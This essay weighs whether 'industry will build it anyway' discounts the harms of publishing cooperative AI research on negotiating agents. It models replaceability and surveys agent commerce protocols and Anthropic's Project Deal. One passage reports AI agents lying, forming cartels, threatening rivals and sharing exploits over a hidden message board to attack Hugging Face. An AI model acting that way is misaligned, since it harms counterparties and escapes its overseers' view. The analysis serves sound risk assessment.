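# The counterfactual impact of cooperative AI research when industry wants multi-agent AI

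## What is cooperative AI research, and how could it do harm?

Cooperative AI is research on helping AI systems and people reach outcomes that are better for all of them, especially in mixed-motive settings, where the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) named the field and set out an agenda that draws on game theory, multi-agent systems and the social sciences. The paper distinguishes cooperative AI from AI alignment, which tries to make an AI system pursue its human principal's goals. Cooperative AI takes the parties' preferences as given and studies how they can reach better outcomes together. Alignment alone does not ensure this, because two groups may each have an AI system that is perfectly aligned with them, and the two systems may still fight or exhaust a resource that both groups need.

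*Cooperative AI*, an introductory forum post by an employee of the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists six descriptions of the field and concludes that the people working in it have not agreed on one. The foundation, a charity that funds cooperative AI research, began with a philanthropic commitment of $15 million. In June 2026 it announced a $10 million funding call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA.

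Suppose a university lab has found a way to train AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf, here by bargaining) to reach agreement more often. In the lab's tests, fewer negotiations fail when a deal acceptable to both sides exists. This matters to the lab because agents may one day bargain for rival firms or governments, where a breakdown could do great harm. Companies, however, want such agents now, to haggle with suppliers over prices and delivery dates. A method that helps a purchasing agent find a deal may also help it bluff, or help several sellers' agents agree to keep prices high. One member of the lab wants to hold the paper back. A colleague replies that companies will work out the method soon enough anyway, so the harm hardly counts. To judge that reply, we need to know what the method adds to an agent's abilities and whom those abilities might hurt.

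### What cooperation requires

Dafoe and colleagues sort cooperation-relevant capabilities, the abilities that affect whether agents can cooperate, into four groups: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They introduce the groups with small games, and cooperation can fail in a different way in each game.

Understanding is the ability to predict what others will do, often by working out what they believe and want. A driver uses it to judge whether a pedestrian staring at a phone has noticed the car. In the game that Dafoe and colleagues use, two researchers, say Ana and Ben, each choose to work on problem C or problem D. Ana prefers C whatever Ben does. Ben is happy with either, so long as Ana works on it too. If Ben does not know what Ana prefers, he may pick D, and they lose a collaboration that both wanted.

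Communication helps when several outcomes are stable and the parties must settle on the same one, because knowing each other's preferences is then not enough. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters gain 1 each if they hunt a stag together and 0 if they hunt hares, while a hunter who goes after the stag alone loses 1.2. They may both know this and still choose hares, because hunting the stag is riskier. If one hunter can tell the other "stag" and be understood, the other does best to hunt the stag too, which gives the speaker good reason to do as announced. Communication helps less when interests conflict. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve, so each has a motive to announce "straight" and to pretend not to hear the other driver announce the same.

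Commitment is the ability to bind oneself to a promise or threat. In heavy traffic, a driver may leave a gap for a car that needs to cross several lanes, but only if that car will keep moving rather than stay in the gap. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why this ability is separate from the other two. In Dafoe and colleagues' version, each player receives 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 1.5 and the cooperator loses 0.5. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 0.5 more by defecting, and better understanding or communication doesn't change that. Now suppose one player can bind herself to cooperate if, and only if, the other does. The other player then gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so cooperating is the better choice.

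Institutions are the conventions, norms and formal rules that shape how the parties interact. Examples include the rule about which side of the road to drive on and the ratings that buyers and sellers leave for each other on an e-commerce site. Some institutions work by linking one encounter to the next. Suppose that, with the payoffs above, a single betrayal ends all later cooperation, and *p* is the chance that there is another round. Steady cooperation then earns 1/(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than the one-time 1.5 from betrayal when *p* exceeds one third.

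An agent may have any of these abilities and seldom use it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, therefore separates capabilities (what a system can do) from propensities (what it tends to do). Its examples of propensities include spite, vengefulness and attachment to a particular idea of fairness. The foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* also distinguishes the skill of deceiving from the inclination to deceive. Pure altruism is not the aim, because an agent that always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma invites exploitation and few people would deploy it.

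This distinction matters for what the lab might release. A method that lets agents bind themselves to promises probably also lets them bind themselves to threats. A method that makes agents less spiteful is much less useful to an extortionist. But the effect of a propensity can also depend on the setting. A readiness to punish may sustain cooperation in one setting and worsen a feud in another.

### Three kinds of downside

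Dafoe and colleagues were frank about the dangers of their own programme, which they group into three classes.

The possible harms begin with exclusion and collusion. Cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, but not necessarily anyone else. Criminals who trade on the dark web rely on reputation systems much as ordinary shoppers do, and bidders in an auction can cooperate to fix the price. In the purchasing case, collusion is probably the most immediate worry, since sellers' agents that are good at reaching agreement with buyers may also be good at reaching it with each other. Dafoe and colleagues cite work in economics and law arguing that pricing algorithms may raise the risk of collusion even when the firms never communicate.

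Another class of harm is coercive by-products. Coercion here means getting something from another party through threats or force, and it draws on the same abilities as cooperation. An agent that understands what another party needs also understands that party's weaknesses. To communicate well when interests only partly align, an agent must learn to send messages that others believe are honest, and a deceiver needs the same skill. People can also use knowledge of how to design good institutions to gain obedience or to bend an existing institution to narrow ends.

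The last class of harms arises because skills in coercion and competition may be part of what makes cooperation work. People sign contracts because a breach brings a penalty. Groups often keep up shared efforts only because they punish free-riders. Competition between groups has also been a major source of cooperation within them, so the best way to train cooperative agents may be to have teams of them compete. Researchers who do this may find it hard to teach agents to cooperate without also teaching them to coerce and compete.

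Recent incidents in industry lend these worries some support. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that after Anthropic trained its Claude models to withstand adversarial agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business contest. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to the combination of that training and some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left both out for a later model. Anderson also discusses a cyberattack on the company Hugging Face by a group of OpenAI's agents. The agents were supposed to work independently but shared exploits over a hidden message board. OpenAI believes that training the agents to work as subordinates in a team had made them more willing to defer to one another.

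Both cases suggest that training agents to deal with other agents can produce collusion and threats that nobody asked for. They are weaker evidence about cooperative AI research itself, because companies produced these systems during their own development work. Many details of the Hugging Face attack were also still unclear when Anderson wrote.

### Whether more cooperation is good on balance

Dafoe and colleagues respond to these dangers with the Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial. It holds that large and widely shared increases in cooperative competence "tend to be, on net, broadly welfare improving". They offer two theoretical arguments and one historical argument for it.

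The first argument is that cooperation helps its participants directly, whereas harm to outsiders arises only as a second-order effect. If cooperative skill spreads widely, most people will be inside some cooperating group, and the direct gains should often outweigh the harm. The argument depends heavily on how widely the skill spreads, and Dafoe and colleagues call the role of social context an important open question. If only the largest retailers could afford negotiating agents, small suppliers might be left worse off, and the argument would not cover them.

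Dafoe and colleagues also argue that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, while gains in cooperative skill add up. If every chess player trains harder, the balance between them hardly changes, but if everyone becomes a better partner, they all have more to gain from each other. The argument is strongest where coercion only transfers wealth and both sides improve at about the same time. For destructive forms of coercion, they appeal to deterrence, arguing that leaders who have nuclear weapons have moderated their aggression towards each other. This is weak evidence, because the nuclear age is a single case and they describe the Cuban Missile Crisis elsewhere in the paper as a near catastrophe.

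The historical argument for cooperation cites the transitions from single cells to multicellular organisms and from tribes to large states, in which larger cooperative structures seem to have done better than smaller, parasitic or rivalrous ones. But a structure can outlast its rivals without making its members happier. Dafoe and colleagues themselves think it plausible that competition between groups drove these transitions, so any account of them should include the groups that lost.

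The hypothesis is a sensible default for the field as a whole, but it doesn't establish whether the side effects of a particular method are good or bad. The lab needs to know that before it asks how many of them would have occurred anyway, because discounting an effect for what others would have done makes it smaller but never turns a harm into a benefit. The discount strengthens the case for publishing if the commercial use of the method is harmful on balance, but weakens it if that use is beneficial because fewer deals fail and nobody is cheated.

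Some cooperative abilities seem more likely to help than harm. An agent can ignore a channel that carries only talk if listening does not benefit it, so skill in using such a channel is hard to use against others. A contract that needs every party's consent seems safer than a device that lets one party bind itself alone. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) takes up a further suggestion from Dafoe and colleagues, that trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that verifies observations may favour honest communication over deception. It is still uncertain to what extent anyone can develop the beneficial capabilities ahead of the harmful ones, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* asks applicants to investigate this.

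### Capability externalities

A project can also do harm by making AI systems more powerful in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, explain the problem by comparing three models. A researcher starts with model A and wants to raise its score on some measure of safety. Model B scores higher than A on that measure and the same on general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning and sequential decision-making. Model C scores higher than A on both. The increase in general capabilities from A to C is a capability externality, a side effect of research that had another purpose.

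Hendrycks and Mazeika do not say that such an increase is bad in itself. A more intelligent model may avoid mistakes, but it may also do more damage when someone misuses it. They object that model C's effect on overall safety is unclear, whereas model B is more plainly an improvement. They recommend that researchers measure and report both quantities. Dividing the goal can also help. Truthfulness, for instance, includes accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches the actual chance of being right) and honesty. Work on accuracy plainly advances general capabilities, so they advise safety researchers to concentrate on calibration and honesty.

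The lab could run the same comparison on its negotiating agents. It would count how many mutually acceptable deals they reach with and without the new training, and test both versions on planning, coding and reasoning. If only the number of deals rises, the method resembles the step from A to B. If the agents strike more deals because they have become better planners, it resembles the step from A to C. Even if the other scores don't change, the agents may have become better at bluffing, which tests of coding and reasoning don't measure.

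The lab therefore has at least three harms to consider, and they can occur separately:

- **General capability.** The method makes agents better at many tasks, including tasks that have nothing to do with cooperation, and so adds to the pace of AI development.
- **Dual-use social skill.** The agents become better at reading, persuading or threatening others, even if their scores on ordinary benchmarks stay where they were. Such a gain is a capability externality too, in the wider sense that includes specific dangerous abilities.
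- **Earlier deployment.** A company that was holding its purchasing agents back, because their negotiations broke down too often, now releases them. This can happen even if the agents gain no dangerous skill at all.

Safety work could lead to earlier deployment by creating a false sense of safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss this objection and reply that many companies clearly lacked credible safety efforts at the time, though they grant that the field should be on guard in future. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes how this mistake could arise with cooperation. An agent may cooperate in a simple experiment only because it is too poor a strategist to see the advantage in defecting. A developer who concludes that the agent is disposed to cooperate will wrongly expect it to keep cooperating as its strategic ability improves.

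### Counterfactual impact and the question at issue

The colleague who wants to publish is making a claim about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if a single project goes ahead and what would have happened without it. This is easily confused with neglectedness, which is how little work a whole problem receives, or would receive, without additional support. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect problems to be neglected when economic preferences don't favor work on them, or when they concern rare disasters or the far future. An additional project in a crowded area will usually change little, but it may still produce the one result that the other projects lacked.

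Differential progress means advancing beneficial or protective abilities relative to dangerous ones, instead of advancing everything together. The Cooperative AI Foundation has made this part of its funding policy, along with a test of whether others would do the work anyway. Its stated reason for seeking differential progress is that the abilities that let an agent honour an agreement could also let it commit to a coercive threat.

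*Cooperative AI* makes a mild form of the colleague's argument. It describes understanding, communication and commitment as potentially dangerous capabilities, but argues that because people outside the field are developing them anyway, the field should study and steer them more than advance them. The colleague goes further and would give little weight to the side effects of advancing them, because companies want the same capabilities. How much of a project's harm would have happened without it, and how much of its benefit? When do the answers justify setting the harm aside?

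## What does the "it will be built anyway" argument claim, and how large a discount follows?

The colleague who wants to publish the negotiating method could set out the case in five steps:

1. Agents that negotiate better are worth money to companies.
2. Other people will therefore develop the method even if the lab does not.
3. They will develop nearly the same method at nearly the same time.
4. Publishing the paper therefore adds little to the harm that would have occurred without it.
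5. An assessment of the project should therefore give that harm little weight.

The second step is a forecast about what firms will do, and it doesn't follow from the first. A method can be valuable to its users and still go undeveloped, for instance because rivals could copy it immediately or because firms fear liability for what their agents agree to. The fifth step assumes that only the difference a project makes should count morally, which most non-consequentialist theories reject. Even if we grant that assumption, the size of the discount depends on how probable the second step is and how close the third is to being true.

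Cecilia Tilli's mild form of the argument in *Cooperative AI* stops at the second step. She doesn't claim that people outside the field would get the same results at the same time, and she calls for extreme caution. The colleague's stronger conclusion needs at least a rough estimate of the counterfactual share, which is the fraction of a project's gross harm that would not have happened without it. The discount is one minus this share.

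### Replaceability in career choice

The reasoning behind the discount comes from career advice. Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their time and money, call it replaceability, meaning the extent to which others would do the same work if a given person did not. The idea became prominent as part of the case for "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Jeff Kaufman (2012), in *History of "Earning to Give"*, looked for the first person to recommend this and found nothing older than Tomasik's (2006) essay *Why Activists Should Consider Making Lots of Money*, until a reader pointed him to a passage the philosopher Peter Unger had published in 1996.

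Replaceability supports earning to give because a charity that turns down one good applicant will usually hire another. Tomasik revised the version of the essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, as late as 2019, so its wording may not be the original. In his example, Alice is chosen over ten other applicants to be campaign coordinator for an advocacy group. She feels good about her work, but forgets that one of the others would have done much of it in her place.

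*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) is an early academic treatment of the idea. In its example, a charity worker called Sophie saves ten lives a week, but her replacement would have saved nine, so she adds one life a week. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harm. Suppose Sophie instead becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company whose emissions hurt people all over the world. Someone else would have taken the job, so she makes others worse off only if the company emits more with her than it would have with her replacement, which MacAskill thinks is unlikely. The colleague's argument has the same structure, with a research method in place of the engineer.

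Career advisers have disagreed about how large the discount is. *Just what is making a difference*, an early article by the advice organisation 80,000 Hours, told readers that most of them would make almost no difference by taking a competitive "ethical" job. The organisation now marks the article as out of date. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours apologised for sometimes presenting a misleadingly simple view. It explained that replaceability shows that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, and that half of a large harm is still a large harm. It listed the colleague's inference, that direct harm doesn't matter because someone else would have caused it, as one misuse of the idea.

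The available estimates for careers suggest a moderate discount. Kuhn observes in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that some firms hire everyone who is good enough, so a person who turns down a job there leaves the firm with one fewer employee. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours replied in a comment that in a standard economic model, one more willing worker adds between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job. He thought diminishing returns would lower the person's impact further, but not enough to make it negligible. MacAskill guessed that half of the benefit of a typical charity job would happen anyway. None of these figures comes close to supporting the claim that harm "hardly counts". Tomasik also warns that replaceability may not apply significantly in every job, in which case the direct harm of working for companies that help speed up AI may be considerable.

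### From jobs to discoveries

Research differs from employment because only one person can fill a vacancy, whereas a second team can find the same result later. In *Superintelligence* (2014), quoted by Haggstrom (2014) in *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, Nick Bostrom describes a discovery as an act that moves the arrival of information from a later time to an earlier one, so its value is the value of having the information sooner. A mathematician who solves a famous problem may show great skill but benefit the world very little if others would soon have solved it. Bostrom allows that a slightly earlier solution can be immensely valuable when someone uses it at once. A slightly earlier harm can be serious for the same reason.

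Cotton-Barratt (2014) turned the idea into a formula in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*. If researchers will solve a problem in year *n* and spend *R* dollars on it that year, one extra dollar today brings the solution forward by 1/*R* years.

For a project costing $500,000, the result depends heavily on what others spend. If they spend $10 million a year on the same problem, the project brings the solution forward by 0.05 years, or about 18 days. If they spend $1 billion a year, the gain is a little over four hours. But most of a company's billion may go on servers and sales, which do little to solve the lab's problem. The formula also treats all dollars as equally productive. Cotton-Barratt assumes that other funders won't change their plans in response, though he notes that early work may attract funders to an area or lead them to put in less.

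### Three meanings of "anyway"

People who say companies will build something anyway may mean that companies will build it eventually, that they will build it just as soon, or that they will build it in the same form.

The claim that the method will eventually arrive is the easiest to defend. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* summarises Bostrom's hypothesis that people will eventually obtain every technological capability the laws of physics allow, as long as scientific and technological development continues. This could be true whether the lab's method would otherwise appear in two months or two centuries. If it would otherwise appear in 2060, publishing it now adds more than thirty years of use, harmful or not.

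A large discount requires that, without the research, the wait for the method would be short compared with the period over which it does harm. Commercial demand is some evidence of a short wait, but it is stronger evidence that the method would arrive eventually, because companies have wanted many things for decades before anyone could supply them.

The claim about form is probably the one people check least. A company that wants to buy steel cheaply may train an agent to find a price both sides accept, without giving it any way to bind itself to a threat. The company may also keep its method secret, whereas extortionists can read the lab's paper. In both respects the lab's version would do more harm than the company's. But the comparison can also favour the lab. If its paper persuades a company to drop a more deceptive agent it was about to release, the project prevents harm on balance even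 though its own agents do some.

### A simple model of the discount

The first two meanings allow a simple calculation if we assume for now that others would build the method in exactly the same form. Suppose the method does harm at a constant rate of *h* a year, and the harm matters for *H* years, perhaps because a better method then replaces it. The gross harm is *hH*.

Let *p* be the probability that others would build the method, and let *D* be the number of years by which the lab brings it forward if they would. In that case the paper adds *D* years of harm, or *hD*. With probability 1 − *p*, nobody else would have built the method within the *H* years, and the paper adds the full *hH*. The expected added harm is therefore

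*h* × [*pD* + (1 − *p*)*H*].

Dividing by the gross harm gives the counterfactual share:

*pD*/*H* + (1 − *p*).

Take a horizon of ten years and a gain of three months, so that *H* = 10 and *D* = 0.25. Three values of *p* then give these results:

| Probability that others build it | Share due to earlier arrival | Share due to the case where nobody else builds it | Counterfactual share | Discount |
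|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0% | 20.0% | 22.0% | 78.0% |
| 95% | 2.4% | 5.0% | 7.4% | 92.6% |
| 99% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 96.5% |

So the colleague can get a large discount from plausible inputs. But at 95%, about two thirds of the remaining harm comes from the 5% case in which nobody else would have built the method, because that case adds ten years of harm instead of three months, forty times as much. Earlier arrival accounts for most of the remaining harm only when *p* exceeds about 97.6%. Below that level, better evidence about whether companies would build the method is usually more useful than a more precise estimate of how many weeks the lab gains. Even if *D* were zero, the remaining share at 95% would still be 5%.

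The result therefore depends heavily on a judgement that people make badly. Few forecasters can reliably tell a 95% chance from a 99% chance, yet the share falls by more than half from the first to the second. Someone who feels "almost certain" that industry will build the method could reasonably choose either figure.

A lab can also easily choose the wrong *D*, which should be the average delay in the cases where others do build the method. That average may be much longer than the most likely delay. For example, the lab might think that without its paper the method would appear three months later with probability 60%, one year later with probability 25%, three years later with probability 10%, and not within the decade with probability 5%. The most likely delay is still three months and *p* is still 95%, but the expected delay, counting the last case as ten years, is 1.2 years, so the share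 is 12% instead of 7.4%.

The share also depends on the horizon. If the method will be obsolete in three years, a gain of three months is a larger part of its life, and the share at 95% rises to about 13%. The share does not measure the absolute size of the harm. A project with a gross harm of 100 units and a share of 7.4% adds 7.4 units, which is more than a project with a gross harm of 5 units adds even with no discount.

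### Where the model fails

The model counts a month of harm as equally bad whenever it falls, which is wrong if safeguards are on the way. For example, if firms will have a reliable test for collusion between agents in two years, and the test will cut the yearly harm by 90%, the gross harm over ten years is 2.8*h* (two full years plus eight years at a tenth of the rate) instead of 10*h*. The three months that the lab adds all fall before the test exists, so they still add 0.25*h*, which is about 9% of the gross harm instead of 2.5%. With *p* at 95%, the counterfactual share rises from 7.4% to 13.5%.

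It would rise further if a single early disaster could do permanent damage. Tomasik, in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive Sum Project*, describes a general risk of fast technological development, that extremely powerful tools may arrive before society has had a chance to work out how to use them well. However, people may start work on safeguards only after they have seen the capability. In that case the paper may bring the safeguards forward too, and the extra three months would matter less.

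Recent work on the timing of AI as a whole also does not assume that all months have the same value. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the interests of people who exist now, with models that allow for progress in safety. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes his conclusion that, for many parameter settings, the best strategy is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence and then pause briefly before full deployment. If he is right, a constant *h* is inadequate, because a month gained early on is a benefit while a month gained just before deployment may be a harm.

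A second weakness is that early design choices can last. The lab's code might let an agent bind itself without the other party's consent. If developers build on the code, this feature may become standard, even though a company working alone would have left it out. Its harm then continues for the full ten years, although the lab brought the method as a whole forward by only three months. If the feature accounts for 10% of the gross harm and the 7.4% share applies to the rest, the overall share is about 17%. A safer feature could become standard in the same way, which would be a reason to publish early.

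Speed-ups can also compound. If a method helps teams of agents divide up their work, and companies use such teams to do AI research, later systems may also arrive sooner, making the total speed-up longer than the three months in the model. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* argues that once AI can fully automate AI research, progress will probably become extremely fast, so a small lead could turn into a decisive advantage. A method for negotiating steel purchases is unlikely to contribute much to this. Forethought also lists AI that helps people find trades and treaties among the capabilities that governments should encourage, so that they arrive before more dangerous ones. If that is right, the earlier arrival of such AI is a benefit.

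Cotton-Barratt points out that solving one problem also speeds up work on others, because it frees the money that others would have spent on solving it. He counts this as a benefit and thinks it rarely changes the result by more than a factor of two. But if the money belongs to a company that will spend it on more powerful agents, the effect may be a further harm.

The model also gives odd results when several projects do similar work. Haggstrom discusses two groups of mathematicians who announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture on the same day. He supposes for the sake of argument that if neither group had found a proof, it would have taken another ten years. On that assumption, neither group made any difference on its own, because the other had a proof too, but together they brought the result forward by a decade. The same problem arises with harm. If ten labs publish similar bargaining methods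 in the same month, each can correctly say that the other nine would have published anyway. Adding up their counterfactual shares gives almost nothing, although together they may have caused years of harm. A funder that supports all ten should therefore compare a world with all of them to a world with none.

### Why strong demand works both ways

The argument starts from commercial demand, and strong demand does raise *p*, which increases the discount. But it also means that companies will adopt the method quickly once it exists, so each month gained leads to wider use. In the model, this raises *h*, and with it the harm to which the discount applies.

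The next example has two methods, again with a horizon of ten years and a gain of three months. The first interests few companies, so it does 1 unit of harm a year. Others would build it with probability 80%, and publishing it adds 2.2 units of harm in total. The second is in great demand, so it does 10 units of harm a year, and others would build it with probability 99%. Its counterfactual share is 3.5%, against 22% for the first, yet publishing it adds almost 3.5 units. With these values of *p* and *D*, publishing the second method adds less harm than publishing the first only if its yearly harm is less than about 6.3 times that of the first.

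Demand may also shorten *D*, since more companies will be working on the same problem. If the lab is one week ahead of them instead of three months, publishing the popular method adds only about 1.2 units, and 1 of those comes from the 1% chance that nobody else would have built it.

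## What are companies already building for agents that trade, negotiate and work together?

The best guide to *p*, the probability that others would build the method without the lab, is what companies have built so far. By December 2026 they had built protocols through which agents find and pay one another, agents that buy or bargain for a principal (the person or firm they act for), and teams of agents that work on one task for one owner. The lab's negotiating method belongs with the bargaining agents, so strong evidence that companies will build payment protocols or teams is weaker evidence that they would build the lab's method.

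### Protocols that connect agents

A protocol is a shared set of message formats and rules that lets programs from different makers work together. In April 2025, Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for agents to exchange requests and tasks. It later donated A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, IBM's competing protocol merged into A2A that August, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in late 2024, connects an agent to tools and data rather than to other agents.

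Two further protocols handle payments. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) the same month, and Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* now lists Meta as a third creator. AP2 covers only the security of a purchase and runs inside a wider commerce protocol, such as the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google uses for checkout in its own AI products.

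Suppose Nadia, who runs an office, wants six desk chairs for no more than $900 and will be on a long flight when her agent buys them. The agent first has to find a seller. Under A2A, a seller's agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Nadia's agent can read the card and send a request without a person arranging the contact. If the shop has no agent, Nadia's agent can browse its product catalogue, for which ACP supplies a format.

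Nadia must also authorise the agent to spend her money. AP2's technical specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol*, does this with mandates, signed statements of what an agent may do. Because Nadia cannot approve the final order, she signs "open" mandates that set limits on the goods and the payment. The screen where she signs must run on ordinary, predictable code, because the specification treats any language model in the chain as a possible attacker. The mandates name her agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.

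The agent then puts together an order, and the seller returns a signed checkout listing the items and price, say $860. Nadia's agent signs a "closed" mandate that contains the checkout's hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the terms. The seller verifies the hash and checks that the order falls within Nadia's limits. The specification does not cover how the two sides arrived at $860.

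To pay, the agent sends a second mandate to the company that holds Nadia's card details. If the payment meets her limits, that company issues a payment credential, which the seller uses to collect the money. To avoid spending the budget twice, the agent may not reuse the open mandates for another order unless it has received a rejection for the first.

ACP reaches a similar result with a simpler design. According to OpenAI's *Key concepts*, the user picks the item in ChatGPT, and OpenAI prepares a one-time payment request with a maximum amount and an expiry date. The seller's payment company turns this into a token, which OpenAI passes to the seller. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* limits each such payment to a single use. The seller can still decline the order, and it handles delivery and customer support as it would for any other sale.

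If the wrong chairs arrive, the mandates and receipts give everyone the same record of what Nadia authorised and what the seller charged. But AP2 leaves others to decide who is liable, even though its documentation lists accountability for a wrong purchase among the problems that made a new protocol necessary. Some retailers have begun to settle liability in their own terms of service. Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents* reports that the American chain Target now treats whatever an agent buys for a shopper as authorised by that shopper.

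| Protocol | What it specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent2Agent | How agents describe themselves, find each other and hand over tasks | What each agent does to carry out the task |
| Model Context Protocol | How an agent connects to tools and data | Which tools to use, and for what purpose |
| Agent Payments Protocol | Mandates, receipts, and who must check them | Choice of product, bargaining, settlement of disputes, passing a mandate to another agent |
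| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Catalogue, cart, checkout and payment token | Whether the deal is a good one, and any haggling before it |

In Dafoe and colleagues' terms, these protocols provide some communication and a narrow form of commitment. Nadia's agent can prove that it has authority to pay, and the seller can prove what it offered. But a standard AP2 mandate covers only one order. The seller can't use it to commit to a lower price next month if Nadia orders again, and neither side can use it to commit to a threat. Someone could add conditional promises later, because AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limit if they also write the rule for checking them. The lab's method for binding agents would still go beyond what the payment protocols now offer, so the argument that companies would have built it anyway is weaker for that part of the lab's work.

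The history of the protocols supports the colleague's claim that others would do nearly the same work at nearly the same time. Google and IBM each built a protocol for agents to talk to each other, and within months one protocol had absorbed the other. Google published a payment protocol in the same month that OpenAI and Stripe jointly published a rival one. If any one of these companies had stayed out, a substitute would probably have appeared soon.

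It is less clear how much anyone uses these protocols. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* announces wide support and some use in production, but an organisation can support a standard and send very little traffic through it. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), by the fraud-prevention company Forter, gives a better measure because it tracks orders that AI agents placed with Forter's client shops. In the week of 23 November 2026, only 20% of these orders went through a commerce protocol, so agents can evidently make most purchases without one.

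Companies have also changed the design of these systems as they learned what sells. According to Eco's *ACP Agentic Commerce Protocol Explained*, OpenAI retired Instant Checkout, the ChatGPT feature for which it had created ACP, in March 2026, after only about a dozen Shopify merchants had adopted it. Eco is a vendor in this market, so its account deserves some caution. Demand continued after this failure, and Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reports that OpenAI tried again later that year with a different design, a ChatGPT wallet that pays through retailers' own checkouts.

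### Agents that buy

The 2026 holiday season was the first in which people could leave much of their shopping to agents, and figures for the agents' role in sales differ enormously. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Stripe's digital wallet, Link, recorded $20 million in orders by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe as a whole processed $40 billion over the same days in 2025, two thousand times as much. Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, predicted that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of sales in the same week of 2026, but "influence" can include a shopper who asks a chatbot for advice and then buys the product herself.

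Growth figures can also mislead. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders as in the previous year's peak season, averaging $218 each, compared with $98 for direct purchases. But the starting number must have been tiny, since Stripe's head of economic research described the technology as three months old. Coin-Turk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*, a Turkish news report, cites another fraud-prevention company, Accertify, which found agent orders at 55% of the retailers it studied, but these orders made up well under 1% of all purchases.

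In the same report, spending by agents through Link was 95% higher on Black Friday than on the Friday before, while total online retail spending in the United States rose about 245%, from $3.8 billion to $13.1 billion. This suggests that agents' share of online spending fell on Black Friday, unless spending by agents outside Link grew much faster.

Most shoppers seem willing to take advice from AI but not to let it buy things for them. In *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, Wahba (2026) reports that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them. Accertify found that 8% had ever let an agent buy something. The research firm eMarketer expects agents to complete $1.44 billion of online retail sales in the United States in 2026, and only 10.6% more in 2027. Such slow growth suggests that companies are not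 about to hand most buying to machines.

Retailers are divided about whether to let agents in. Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, from its shop, though it was reportedly reconsidering by the end of November. United Airlines prohibits outside agents from booking flights. Walmart plans to admit Muse on its own conditions, and it lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200. So far these disputes are about who may place an order at the listed price. A large retailer has little to gain from an agent that haggles over that price, which may be one reason shopping agents have spread faster than haggling agents.

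### Agents that bargain

Automated bargaining has a longer commercial history in procurement, where prices are often negotiable and a large buyer has thousands of small suppliers that its staff never find time to negotiate with. By 2022, Walmart was using a chatbot from the start-up Pactum to negotiate terms with some suppliers. This is close to the use the lab has in mind, although the chatbot negotiated with people rather than other agents.

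The most informative trial with agents as both buyers and sellers is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees, gave each a budget of $100, and had its model Claude interview them about what they wanted to sell and buy. A Claude agent for each employee then posted listings, made offers and closed deals over the company's chat system. Nobody could intervene once the market opened. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later exchanged the actual goods.

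The agents bargained in plain English with no set negotiation protocol, and Anthropic does not describe any special training for the task. If a general-purpose model can already do this, the next one will provide some of what a specialised lab would add, even if nobody works on negotiation. This is the best support in the trial for a high *p*.

Anthropic also tested whether a stronger model bargains better. In two of the market's four runs, it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. When an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken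 folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

The people who got worse deals did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals almost the same whichever model represented them. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to sales or prices after Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave such instructions.

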